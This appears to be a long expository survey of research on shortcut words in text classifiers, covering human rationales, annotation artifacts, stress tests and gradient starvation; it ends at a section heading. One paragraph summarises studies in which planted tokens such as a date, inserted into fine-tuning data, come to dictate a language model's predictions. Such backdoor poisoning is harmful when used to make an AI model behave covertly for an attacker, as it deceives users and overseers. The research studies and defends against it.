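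Gaze doesn't correspond closely to highlights either. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used webcams to track people's gaze as they searched a paragraph for the answer to a question. Reading times identified the words of the correct answer with an average AUC of 0.59 to 0.73, depending on the language and how the data were filtered. An attribution method applied to fine-tuned language models scored higher, at about 0.67 to 0.96. Webcams are less precise than laboratory equipment, which may explain part of the gap. But people who spent longer on a text were also more likely to answer wrongly, so a long look can reflect difficulty rather than importance.

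Eye movements can show where readers spend time, but not which word would change their verdict. A short look doesn't prove that a word was unimportant, because people can read a "not" without looking straight at it. Readers take in about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the point they are looking at and 14 or 15 to the right, according to research cited in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026). The review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) points out that comparisons between gaze and models also vary with the network layer, the measure and the task.

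### Giving people the words that suffice for a model

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave people and models the same words to judge. Their method, input reduction, deletes the word that contributes least to the model's confidence, and repeats this as long as the model's answer stays the same. To get the shortest possible result, their program also tried deleting other low-ranked words at each step.

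Researchers shortened the second sentence in pairs used for natural language inference, as well as questions about a paragraph or a picture. On average, 1.5 words of each sentence and about 2.3 words of each question remained. In one pair, the first sentence describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second is "Two man is dancing on the street." The model labeled this a contradiction with 98% confidence. It gave the same answer with 71% confidence when only "dancing" was left, although that word agrees with the first sentence.

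Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They showed the originals to one group of people and the reduced versions to another. In a separate test, people chose between the reduced version and one of equal length made by deleting words at random. All figures are percentages. For questions about a paragraph, the first two figures measure how closely people's answers matched the correct one.

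| Task | People, original text | People, reduced text | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| Inference: neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Inference: contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| Question about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| Question about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

The model scores 100% on the reduced texts because the procedure stops before its answer changes. People did much worse, and for most of the text tasks they had little preference between the model's words and random ones. On the inference task, people averaged 47% with the reduced texts, down from 69% with the full sentences. Guessing without the remaining words would average 33% across the three classes, whatever the guess, so those words still gave some information about the label. Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the reduced texts lack the information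 to support any label is therefore a little too strong for this task.

A word can be enough for a model to keep its answer without being the main reason for that answer, so this result doesn't show that "dancing" decided the answer to the full sentence. Feng and colleagues blame much of the effect on the models' overconfidence about fragments, which training had never taught them to be unsure about.

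Another of their examples is more convincing because the altered text is still close to an ordinary question. A paragraph says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, trained before a match. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the procedure deletes "Broncos" first. Readers could then no longer tell which team the question is about, but the model still gave the correct answer with about 90% confidence. Readers needed a word that the model did not, which is the reverse of what happened with "performances" in the earlier example.

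### Do large language models overlap more with people?

These models were all small, and most are now outdated. A large language model can classify a text from instructions and also list the words behind its answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares such lists with human rationales, the words that people mark as their reasons. The revised paper covers four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Each model first classified the text, and Brandl and Eberle used its list only if the label was correct.

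They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words that both sides mark or both leave unmarked, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how many words each side marks. For the two imaginary readers who share six marked words, pₒ is 0.80 and pₑ is about 0.66, so kappa is 0.42.

On English film-review sentences, kappa for agreement between models and people was mostly 0.4 to 0.6. On news articles checked for signs of forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48. Agreement was better for excessive overtime and for physical and sexual violence, which have obvious keywords such as "hours" and "violence", than for the abuse of vulnerable people. When the models had to mark evidence for or against climate claims, kappa was only 0.12 to 0.24.

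Part of this decline occurs because the tasks are hard for people. Agreement among the three annotators of the climate claims was only 0.36. Human agreement was high on the news articles, though. In 100 articles that two people had annotated, both marked 73% of the words that either marked. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to an overlap of roughly a third, so the models were far from human agreement on the news articles.

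Brandl and Eberle also masked words to see how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. It fell at least as quickly when they masked the words a model had listed as when they masked the words people had highlighted, especially over the first tenth of the text. The models' lists therefore included words that influenced the answer, rather than just plausible ones. Attribution methods did worse on this test, often giving high scores to the marker that opens the text or to source labels such as "Reuters" and "CNN". The comparison was somewhat unfair to these methods, because Brandl and Eberle had ordered the listed and highlighted words by testing which had the largest effect.

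In the news articles, the most influential human highlights tended to be words about people, such as "victims", "poverty" and "children". The models' lists had more words about institutions, places and quantities, such as "trafficking", "Xinjiang" and "hundreds". Both kinds of words are relevant to forced labour, so a low kappa here doesn't imply that the model used a superfluous word.

Other recent comparisons look at reasons rather than words. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), people and language models chose from a set of reasons for their ethical judgements. The people and models all rejected one excuse about a toll booth, but most people called it irrelevant to the duty in question, while every model called it morally wrong. Overall, though, Claude agreed closely with the human annotators on labels and chose reasons similar to theirs.

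*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found a similar gap between scores and explanations. GPT-4o's scores agreed with two human raters' scores at 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the models' written reasons were only moderately similar to a rater's. Only one rater's written reasons were available, so it is unknown how similar two people's reasons would have been.

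These results don't show that the overlap has grown since 2020, because the studies used different texts and methods. Sen and colleagues used attention weights, while Brandl and Eberle asked the models for their reasons. On short reviews, the overlap between Sen and colleagues' best network and a person was already almost as high as the overlap between two people, so it had little room to grow. Both studies found less overlap on harder material. The film-review sentences are probably in the language models' training data, and Brandl and Eberle can't rule out that the human highlights are too, which would make even the good results less impressive.

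### Disagreement and justification

People disagree so much about which words to highlight that a mismatch between a model and one reader means little. Hayati and colleagues' annotators agreed on the style of a text 73% of the time but on individual words only 28% of the time. In Kreiss and colleagues' study of crime reports, agreement was 0.16 on the words highlighted for the reader's own view of guilt and 0.08 on those highlighted for the writer's view, where 0 is chance, although the measure tends to give low scores when people mark so few words. Mihaila reports agreement of 0.46 for hateful and offensive posts and 0.84 for film reviews. The film review figure comes from two people who checked highlights proposed by a language model, which makes agreement easier.

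Some of this disagreement comes from habit. Sen and colleagues found that some people mark single keywords and others mark whole sentences. Some of it arises because people interpret the text differently. One review in their study complains about the food but recommends the place for a quick meal. One person called it positive and marked "go for it", while another called it negative and marked "otherwise look elsewhere".

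Researchers can allow for this by comparing the model with several people and those people with one another. In 50-word reviews, each person marked 10 to 12 words, but all three agreed on only about five. The two-directional network matched those shared words best. Disagreement among people therefore explains much of the difference between a model and any single reader, but not why the network's agreement with people fell faster than people's agreement with one another as the reviews grew longer.

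The other objection is that highlights record how people justify a verdict, which may not be how they reached it. Sen and colleagues' participants marked words after deciding, and Kreiss and colleagues' participants did so after submitting a rating they could not change. For one of the film-review collections that Brandl and Eberle used, annotators received the correct label and marked words to support it. Words that seem too ordinary to mark may also influence a reader. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that even highly informative highlights were unlikely to help a model classify a text correctly, and that the unmarked words around them also affected the result. This evidence is about models, but it is a reason not to assume that highlights contain all the information a text gives its reader.

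This weakens any comparison between highlights and attribution scores, because highlights are a person's account of their reasons, while attribution scores estimate what affected a calculation. Still, the words people highlight can match the words that affect their judgement. Kreiss and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which hedges such as "allegedly" changed what readers thought the writer believed, but not how guilty they thought the suspect was. In their own study, participants highlighted hedges more often when the question was about the writer.

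## Which superfluous words have turned out to decide predictions?

Researchers have claimed that a handful of individual superfluous words decide predictions, but the strength of their evidence varies widely. A correlation in the training data is the weakest evidence, because it shows only that a model could have learned to use the word. A high weight or attribution score suggests that a trained model does use the word, though perhaps too little to change an answer. A mismatch between attribution scores and human highlights therefore doesn't show that any particular superfluous word decided the answer. The strongest evidence is a prediction that changes when someone edits only the word in question.

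### Negation words in natural language inference

The sentence pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI (called MNLI earlier) come from online workers, who each received a sentence, such as a photo caption, and wrote three others to go with it: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined how this procedure affected the wording.

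A simple classifier trained on the second sentences alone chose the correct label for 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs and for 53.9% and 52.3% of the pairs in MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common class would have given 34% to 35%. The task should be impossible without the first sentence, since "The pets are sitting on a couch" follows from some sentences and contradicts others. The problem extends beyond these two collections. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), one-sentence models did better than always choosing the most common class on six of ten inference datasets.

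To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

The score is zero if the word is no more common in that class than elsewhere, and it rises as the word becomes more typical of the class. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" scored high for "contradicts". So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", because many of the photos show dogs. Sentences that follow from the first one tended to contain general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", while those that might be true often added a detail or a reason.

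Gururangan and colleagues attribute these patterns to shortcuts that workers used to write quickly. For example, negation is an easy way to make a sentence false. Given a description of a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". The instructions may also have influenced the workers. For a sentence about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and the sentence about pets on a couch. These samples could explain "animals" and "outdoors", but not the negation words, because the sample contradiction doesn't contain any.

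A dataset built differently supports the explanation. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) turned questions and their right or wrong answers into statements, so nobody had to invent a false sentence. In the same kind of count, no negation words were among the words most typical of the wrong answers, and a statement's length was almost unrelated to its label. In SNLI, by contrast, half of the second sentences with at least 12 tokens were labeled "neither".

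The word "nobody" is common in contradictions, and it helps a classifier identify one without seeing the sentence it contradicts. But this classifier has only the one sentence to use, so its success can't show that a model given both sentences relies on the same words.

Gururangan and colleagues therefore tested three models that read both sentences. On SNLI, these models were 92% to 93% accurate on the easy pairs, which the one-sentence classifier had got right, and 69% to 73% accurate on the hard pairs, which it had got wrong. On MultiNLI's first test set, accuracy fell from 85% to 88% on easy pairs to between 56% and 64% on hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models owe most of their success to the easy pairs. Those pairs account for 72% to 73% of the models' correct answers on SNLI, but they also make up 67% of the test set, so the conclusion is less damning than it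 sounds. A model that copied the one-sentence classifier would get every hard pair wrong, so these models must have made considerable use of the first sentence. The hard pairs may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to word choice.

The errors on MultiNLI point more directly to negation. In the training set used for *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of 206,175 pairs (0.7%) combine one of the four negation words with the label "follows". Standard models tend to do worst on pairs that contain a negation word but belong to the "neither" class, as expected if the models treat negation as a sign of contradiction. This still compares different texts, but Ravuru and Srivastava later confirmed through their edits that BERT depends on negation in the second sentence.

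### "Spielberg" in film reviews

The name "Spielberg" had a large positive weight in Wang and Culotta's logistic regression on 10,662 film-review sentences. They explain that many of his films get good reviews, so his name often appears beside praise. If he made a bad film, the classifier could mistake complaints about it for praise.

Because the model is linear, the name's weight shows exactly how deleting it would change the odds of "positive". For this dataset, Wang and Culotta counted a weight as strong if it was at least 1.0. A word with a weight of 1.0 multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.7, so it changes the answer only if the rest of the sentence gives "positive" a probability between 27% and 50%. A sentence with one clear complaint and little else could easily fall in that range, but a thoroughly negative one would not.

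Wang and Culotta also looked for evidence that the name makes no difference to the correct label. For each sentence containing a word, they searched the dataset for the most similar context with another word in its place, comparing up to five words on either side. They then averaged the difference between the labels:

τ = (1/N) Σ (yₛ − yₛ*)

Here s is a sentence containing the word, s* is its closest match, N is the number of such sentences, and y is 1 for positive and −1 for negative. The phrase "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin". Both sentences were positive, so this pair contributes zero. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched the same phrase with "rare" instead of "refreshing". The sentence with "rare" was negative, so this pair contributes 2.

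The matched pairs compare the sentences' existing labels, so they help to show that "Spielberg" is superfluous but not that it decided any of the model's answers. Wang and Culotta came closest to testing its influence when they removed spurious words from the vocabulary and measured the classifier's performance again. Performance, measured by AUC, improved by up to 20% on sentences where such words had pointed to the wrong class and fell by about 20% where they had pointed to the right one. Spurious words therefore had a considerable effect as a group, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of "Spielberg" alone.

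A filmgoer guessing the verdict of an unread review might well use the name "Spielberg" too, though it looks odd in a list of positive words. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports that "Chicago" predicts fake reviews, which is harder to make sense of at first.

### "She" in a medical newsgroup

In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), Arras, Horn and colleagues trained models to sort posts from online discussion groups into 20 topics. They trained on 11,314 posts and tested on 7,532 later ones. One model was a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, has a weight for each word. The model multiplies each weight by a value that rises with the word's frequency in the post and its rarity across posts, rather than by a plain count.

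Arras and colleagues scored each word in the test posts by multiplying its weight by this value and adding a small share of the bias. "She" ranked 20th among all words as evidence for the medical newsgroup, mainly because a single medical post used it 18 times. The high rank therefore reflects that post more than how the model generally identifies medical posts. The word must have had a positive weight for the repetition to count in favour of the medical group, but they don't explain where that weight came from. Posts about patients may mention women more often than posts about computer graphics.

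The names "pat", "henry" and "nicho" ranked 7th, 13th and 20th for the newsgroup on space. In the training posts, 79.1% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in that newsgroup, and "nicho" appeared in nine of its posts and nowhere else. The names probably belonged to regular participants. Like "she", they seem bizarre in a list of supposedly typical words, but much less so when read alongside the posts they came from.

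The second model, a neural network, ranked words such as "symptoms", "treatments" and "medication" highest for medicine. It started from word vectors that an earlier program had learned from a large amount of unlabelled text. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so what the network learned about one medical term could carry over to another. Some of its top words had never appeared in the training posts. It could use "weightlessness" as evidence for the space newsgroup, even though the word was missing from the training data and so had no weight in the linear model.

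The network scanned each post with 800 filters that responded to pairs of neighbouring words, and kept only each filter's strongest response. Eighteen uses of "she" therefore couldn't add up as they did in the linear model.

Despite relying on more sensible words, the network was not noticeably more accurate than the linear model, at 80.19% against 80.10%, a difference of about seven posts. Arras and colleagues also built a summary of each post from its word scores and tested how well the topic could be predicted from the summaries alone. The network's summaries gave 80.8% accuracy and the linear model's 79.8%, a difference significant only at the 10% level. They checked the neural network's scores by deleting words but did not do the same for the linear model, so attribution scores are the only evidence about "she". In the post that raised its rank, the pronoun also counted towards the correct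 newsgroup.

### "And true is true"

In natural language inference, adding "and" plus a statement that is always true to a sentence doesn't change the correct label, because the sentence still claims the same thing. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) used this in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* to edit every pair in MultiNLI's two development sets. They added "and true is true" to the second sentence in one test, "and false is not true" to the second sentence in another, and "and true is true" five times to the first sentence in a third.

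The table gives the accuracy of six models on one of the two sets, in percent. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Original pairs | "And true is true" | "And false is not true" | "And true is true" five times, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked LSTM | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Combined models with gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| Single-layer LSTM, averaged | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
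| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| Simple LSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| Sum of word vectors | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

Adding four uninformative words cut accuracy by 27 percentage points for the model that did best on the original pairs. Since the labels stayed the same, the added words must have turned a correct answer into a wrong one for at least 27% of the pairs. This is much better evidence than a weight or a correlation, because it compares the model's answers to the same pair with and without the added words.

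Such wording may seem unnatural and might confuse people too, so Naik and colleagues asked three annotators to label some of the edited pairs. Their labels matched the correct ones 91% of the time when "and true is true" was added to the second sentence and 85% of the time for the version that repeats the phrase five times, similar to human agreement on the ordinary pairs. Naik and colleagues give no such figure for "and false is not true".

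Naik and colleagues found that adding "and false is not true" made all the models wrongly choose "neither" more often. The models did not wrongly label more pairs as contradictions, although the research on negation suggests that "not" should have led them to do so. The other two additions also increased wrong "neither" answers. For the model with gated attention, these errors rose from 33% of all mistakes to 85% when the second sentence ended in "and true is true".

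Naik and colleagues attribute this to the models treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. The added words appear in only one of the sentences, so they reduce the proportion of shared words, and the models default to "neither". The phrase with "not" lowered scores by 3 to 10 points more than "and true is true", but it is also one word longer and adds more unfamiliar words. Isolating the effect of "not" would require comparing the phrase with an equally long one that contains no negation.

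Negation still causes some mistakes in ordinary text. Naik and colleagues read 100 of the best model's errors and attributed 29% to shared words or the lack of them and 13% to negation. In one pair, the first sentence says that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* is dwindling, and the second says that people no longer attend it enthusiastically. The model labeled the pair a contradiction, although the second sentence follows from the first. Naik and colleagues inferred the cause from the text and did not test it by editing the sentences.

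They also added "and false is not true" to copies of the training pairs. The simple LSTM then reached 68.9% on pairs with that phrase, up from 51.4%, but only 49.0% when the added phrase was "green is not red". It had learned to ignore that particular phrase rather than empty statements in general.

Of these cases, the appended truths would probably surprise a reader most, because no background knowledge makes "true is true" relevant. The phrase also didn't accompany the "neither" class in the training data. A word can therefore decide an answer without its own link to a class, by changing some other feature that the model uses. Most of this evidence is old, however. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) notes that nearly all research on inference models with altered input predates models that follow instructions.

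### Names and dates in recent experiments

More recent experiments have tested how a name like "Spielberg" affects a neural network. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, inserted the names of randomly chosen actors into film reviews, so that one actor always appeared in positive reviews and another always in negative ones. They altered only 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 75. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and replaced the actors' names in about 10,000 test reviews.

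| Test reviews | Original name | Name tied to positive reviews | Name tied to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The rest of the review stayed the same, so the name alone changed the model's classification of at least 30% of the positive reviews and 36% of the negative ones. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review that contained the name tied to the opposite class.

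To find out how the name had this effect, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on reviews with an unrelated name but replaced some of its internal activations with those produced by the name tied to negative reviews. They replaced activations only in the first layer and a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the name itself was in the text, so these few components account for a little over half of the effect. The heads attend mainly to the name and push the model towards a class largely regardless of the rest of the review.

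Eshuijs and colleagues made each name correlate perfectly with one class, whereas a real director has both successes and failures. They also tested a weaker correlation, in which 80% of the reviews with a given name belonged to its class and each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training set. Accuracy then fell by 4 points. This result is probably a better guide to the effect of "Spielberg" than the figures in the table, although his name may be much more common in a real collection.

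Planted tokens can also decide the predictions of newer models. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They inserted tokens that accompanied one class into the training texts. In an example on the paper's project page, the token was a single date. The base model assigned 14,003 of 25,000 texts to one class and 10,997 to the other. After training with a date tied to the first class, the split was 24,686 to 314. With a date tied to the second, it was 512 to 24,488.

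A reader would have no reason to connect a date with either class, so anyone who didn't know about the training data would find this as surprising as "true is true". The experiment was extreme, since the researchers had modified every training text. The counts also compare separately trained models rather than one model's answers before and after an edit. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, which covers models from Meta, Apple and Snowflake, warns that a single token can dominate predictions because of an accident in the data as well as deliberate tampering.

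*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a case that nobody planted. Probes trained to detect malicious requests wrongly flag 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing words such as "kill". Without reworded versions of the same questions to compare, it is unclear how many of these errors the words caused.

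## Why does training favour such a word over the meaning?

A model can learn to use a superfluous word only if the word appears more often with one class than with another. In a large dataset, most common words do, at least slightly. Models leave some strong correlations unused, but training tends to favour the features that reduce the error soonest, and a single word often does that sooner than the meaning of a sentence.

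### Small biases in large collections

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, defend the strict view mentioned earlier, on which every correlation between a single word and a class is spurious. They argue that understanding language means combining pieces of meaning, each of which reveals little about the whole. "Amazing" usually accompanies praise, but a competent speaker also understands it in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They call a task that requires this ability a competency problem. With two classes, its data should satisfy the following condition for every word:

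p(positive | the word is present) = 0.5

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to a system that only has to sort film reviews accurately. Their condition applies to data meant to teach or test an understanding of language.

People who write or select examples are unlikely to meet this condition, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show why. A person draws an example from an ideal collection in which the condition holds. If the example contains a certain word and has the negative label, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Of the examples with that word, half are positive, and the person keeps them all. The other half are negative, and the person keeps only a fraction 1 − r of those. The positive share therefore becomes:

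0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 the share stays at 50%, and with r = 1 it reaches 100%. An r of only about 0.18 is enough to raise it to 55%, which means the person discards fewer than one in five of the negative examples with the word. Gardner and colleagues claim that the outcome resembles the biases in existing datasets, such as workers' use of negation words to write contradictions, but they don't claim that annotators work like this.

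Collecting more examples from the same people leaves the share at 55%. Adding people helps if their habits differ, because their biases can then cancel out. It helps less with habits they share, such as those they picked up from reading the same instructions.

To find biased words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's appearances that have a given label, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of appearances. If a word appears 900 times and 55% of those texts are positive, z is 0.05 divided by 0.5/30, or 3.0. If it appears only 90 times with the same share, z is 0.95, which could easily be chance, so the same bias is detectable only in the larger collection.

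A z of 3.0 would be convincing if someone had tested only that word. But SNLI has 28,000 different words, and nearly 40 of them would score that high by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a much stricter limit, equivalent to a z of about 5. In a two-class collection, a word with 55% of its appearances in one class would pass that limit after about 2,500 appearances.

Very many words in SNLI passed this limit, but far fewer did in a sample about a quarter of the size. The highest-scoring words included "for" and "to" for the "neither" class, and "there" and "near" for "follows". Such words favour a class only slightly but appear very often. Pointwise mutual information, which earlier researchers used to find "nobody" and "sleeping", tends to miss them because it ignores how often a word appears.

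Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models pick up these mild biases. They used a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. They gave it a single word as one sentence of a pair and left the other sentence empty. For each class, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest. The average probability of the class was higher for the high-scoring words, by 14.7 points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". For RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was only 2.2 points.

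The effect is smaller on RTE, as expected if larger collections make mild biases easier to learn, but the comparison also involves two different models. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a pair with only one word in it is very unnatural, and a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence. A shift of 8 to 15 points would seldom change a confident answer.

### The objection to balancing every word

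If biased words cause the problem, one could add or remove examples until every word appears equally often with each class. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that this would do too little and, taken further, too much. They illustrate the first part with four training texts:

| Text | Class |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
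| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once in each class, so no single word reveals the answer. But a model could get all four texts right by memorising the word pairs. It would then call "not very good" positive, because the text contains "very good", and it would have to guess when the text is just "good".

If one also balanced the pairs, each of these texts would have to appear equally often with both labels, leaving nothing to learn. The same is true of any collection if one balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Gardner and colleagues don't propose going that far, since they want models to learn from combinations. But the example shows that a collection can meet their condition and still reward memorisation.

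Schwartz and Stanovsky see a similar problem in datasets whose builders filtered out the examples that a model solved too easily. On HellaSWAG, one such dataset, the first models scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that larger models find subtler correlations, but the scores would also rise if the models had become better at understanding language.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that models need many of these correlations. Someone who hears the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" assumes that it refers to the present, and most people expect a person who receives a gift to be happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but readers depend on them because writers leave so much out. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite an estimate that writers state only 12% of the information a text conveys. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would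 not learn such assumptions.

Balance would also require people to write strangely. *Informativeness and Invariance* shows this with an invented grammar for sentences such as "The pizza is delicious" and "The sushi isn't delicious". Suppose people express 90% of both their praise and their complaints directly, and the rest through a negation, as in "isn't disappointing". Then 90% of the sentences with a favourable adjective are positive, even if the examples were selected fairly. For both the adjectives and the negations to be uninformative, people would have to use a negation in half of all praise and half of all complaints.

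Suppose also that reviewers like pizza slightly more than sushi, so 55% of sentences about pizza are positive. With enough sentences, the z-test would flag both "pizza" and "delicious", and it would flag "delicious" much more strongly. The test finds words a model could use, but it can't show which of them are superfluous.

Balancing helps most with superfluous words. A word like "not" has to affect the answer, but Joshi and colleagues describe two ways a model can come to rely on it too much. The training data may link "not" to one class, or the model may have failed to learn how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negation. The second problem can remain even when the data don't link "not" to one class.

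Their results for RoBERTa-large suggest that something similar happens with shared words. They tested it on pairs in which most or all of the second sentence's words also appear in the first, but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The model classified 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI correctly, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shared words. The HANS pairs require understanding passive sentences and words such as "probably", which rarely matter in MNLI. Some of the model's apparent dependence on shared words may therefore be a failure to understand unfamiliar grammar.

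### How an easy word slows the learning of others

Training changes a model's weights in proportion to its error, the gap p − y between the predicted probability and the label. At the start of training the gap is 0.5 in size, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a positive review that mentions "excellent performances" adds 0.05 to the weights of both "excellent" and "performances".

If "performances" already has a weight of 2.94, that word alone gives a probability of 95%. The error on the same review has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, so the review adds only 0.005 to the weight of "excellent". It would take about ten such reviews to raise that weight as much as one review did at the start.

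| Probability from "performances" alone | Size of the error | Added to the weight of "excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The formula treats the two words alike, so whichever gains weight first slows the learning of the other. "Performances" has an advantage because it appears in more of the favourable reviews than "excellent" does. The error never reaches zero, so a model can still learn about "excellent" if training continues for long enough, but developers often fine-tune a model on the same examples only a few times.

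Training corrects the model much more strongly when the easy word points to the wrong label. If a negative review complains of "lackluster performances" and the model gives it a 95% probability of being positive, the error is 0.95, 19 times as large as on the favourable review. The correction lowers the weights of both words by 0.095. A few such reviews can therefore teach the model a lot, but the collection has to contain them. If they make up only 5% of the reviews that mention performances, and no other word has any influence, the corrections cancel once the model gives these reviews a 95% probability of being positive, because in every 100 reviews, 95 errors of 0.05 balance 5 errors of 0.95.

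*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It considers a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second. As the model learns the common feature, its error shrinks, so it has less error left from which to learn the rarer one.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea from how common a feature is to its strength, which measures how much the feature contributes to the network's internal description of the training data. In that paper's definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 reduces the trained model's response to feature 2:

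dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Here s₁ is the strength of feature 1, and z₂* is the model's response to feature 2 at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens when feature 1 is stronger and the examples mix the two features slightly. The proof assumes two classes, two features, a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model during training. Fine-tuned language models don't meet all these assumptions, so the proof supports the general mechanism but can't be used to predict which word a particular model will favour.

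In a small experiment in the same paper, a slight change to the data made a network ignore a useful feature. The network had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network relied on horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different training algorithm and several standard methods of preventing overfitting made no difference.

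Starvation can also be useful. A model that never learned the weaker features has not learned their accidental quirks either, which helps if new texts have the same dominant feature as the training texts. Starvation becomes a problem when the dominant feature is a word like "performances" and the new texts use that word differently.

### Simple features before complex ones

Training may also favour a feature because it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier that has to distinguish white swans from bears. Colour alone gives the right answer for almost every picture except those of polar bears. Shape would work for polar bears too, but it takes a more complicated calculation.

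To test this preference, Shah and colleagues built datasets in which any one of several features was enough to determine the class. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary between the classes needed fewer straight pieces. The simplest feature needed only one, a cut between low and high values. For the others, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, which took several cuts to separate.

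Shah and colleagues then shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. The networks did no better than chance when the simplest feature was shuffled, but performed as well as before when all the others were, so they had ignored every complex feature. Networks trained on images of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle similarly used only the digit, although either one identified the class.

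In one dataset, the networks relied on the simplest feature even though it was less reliable than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues had added enough noise to it that a classifier using it alone could reach only 95% accuracy, while the complex features still allowed 100%. Gradient starvation may explain this, because a feature that quickly gets 95% of the examples right leaves little error to learn from on those examples.

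These datasets are artificial because a "feature" is hard to define in real data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a rigorous definition and establishes the bias more thoroughly, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

The presence of a word is about as simple as a feature of text can be, and a linear model needs only one weight for it. But no set of word weights can classify Schwartz and Stanovsky's four texts correctly. The positive texts, "very good" and "not bad", together contain the same words as the negative texts, "very bad" and "not good", so both pairs get the same total score. Yet each positive text needs a positive score and each negative text needs a negative one. A model therefore has to represent combinations of words to classify all four.

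A language model already represents many combinations of words before fine-tuning begins. It learns a lot about grammar by predicting missing words during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. It may therefore be able to use a grammatical feature almost as easily as the presence of a word.

### "The" against grammar

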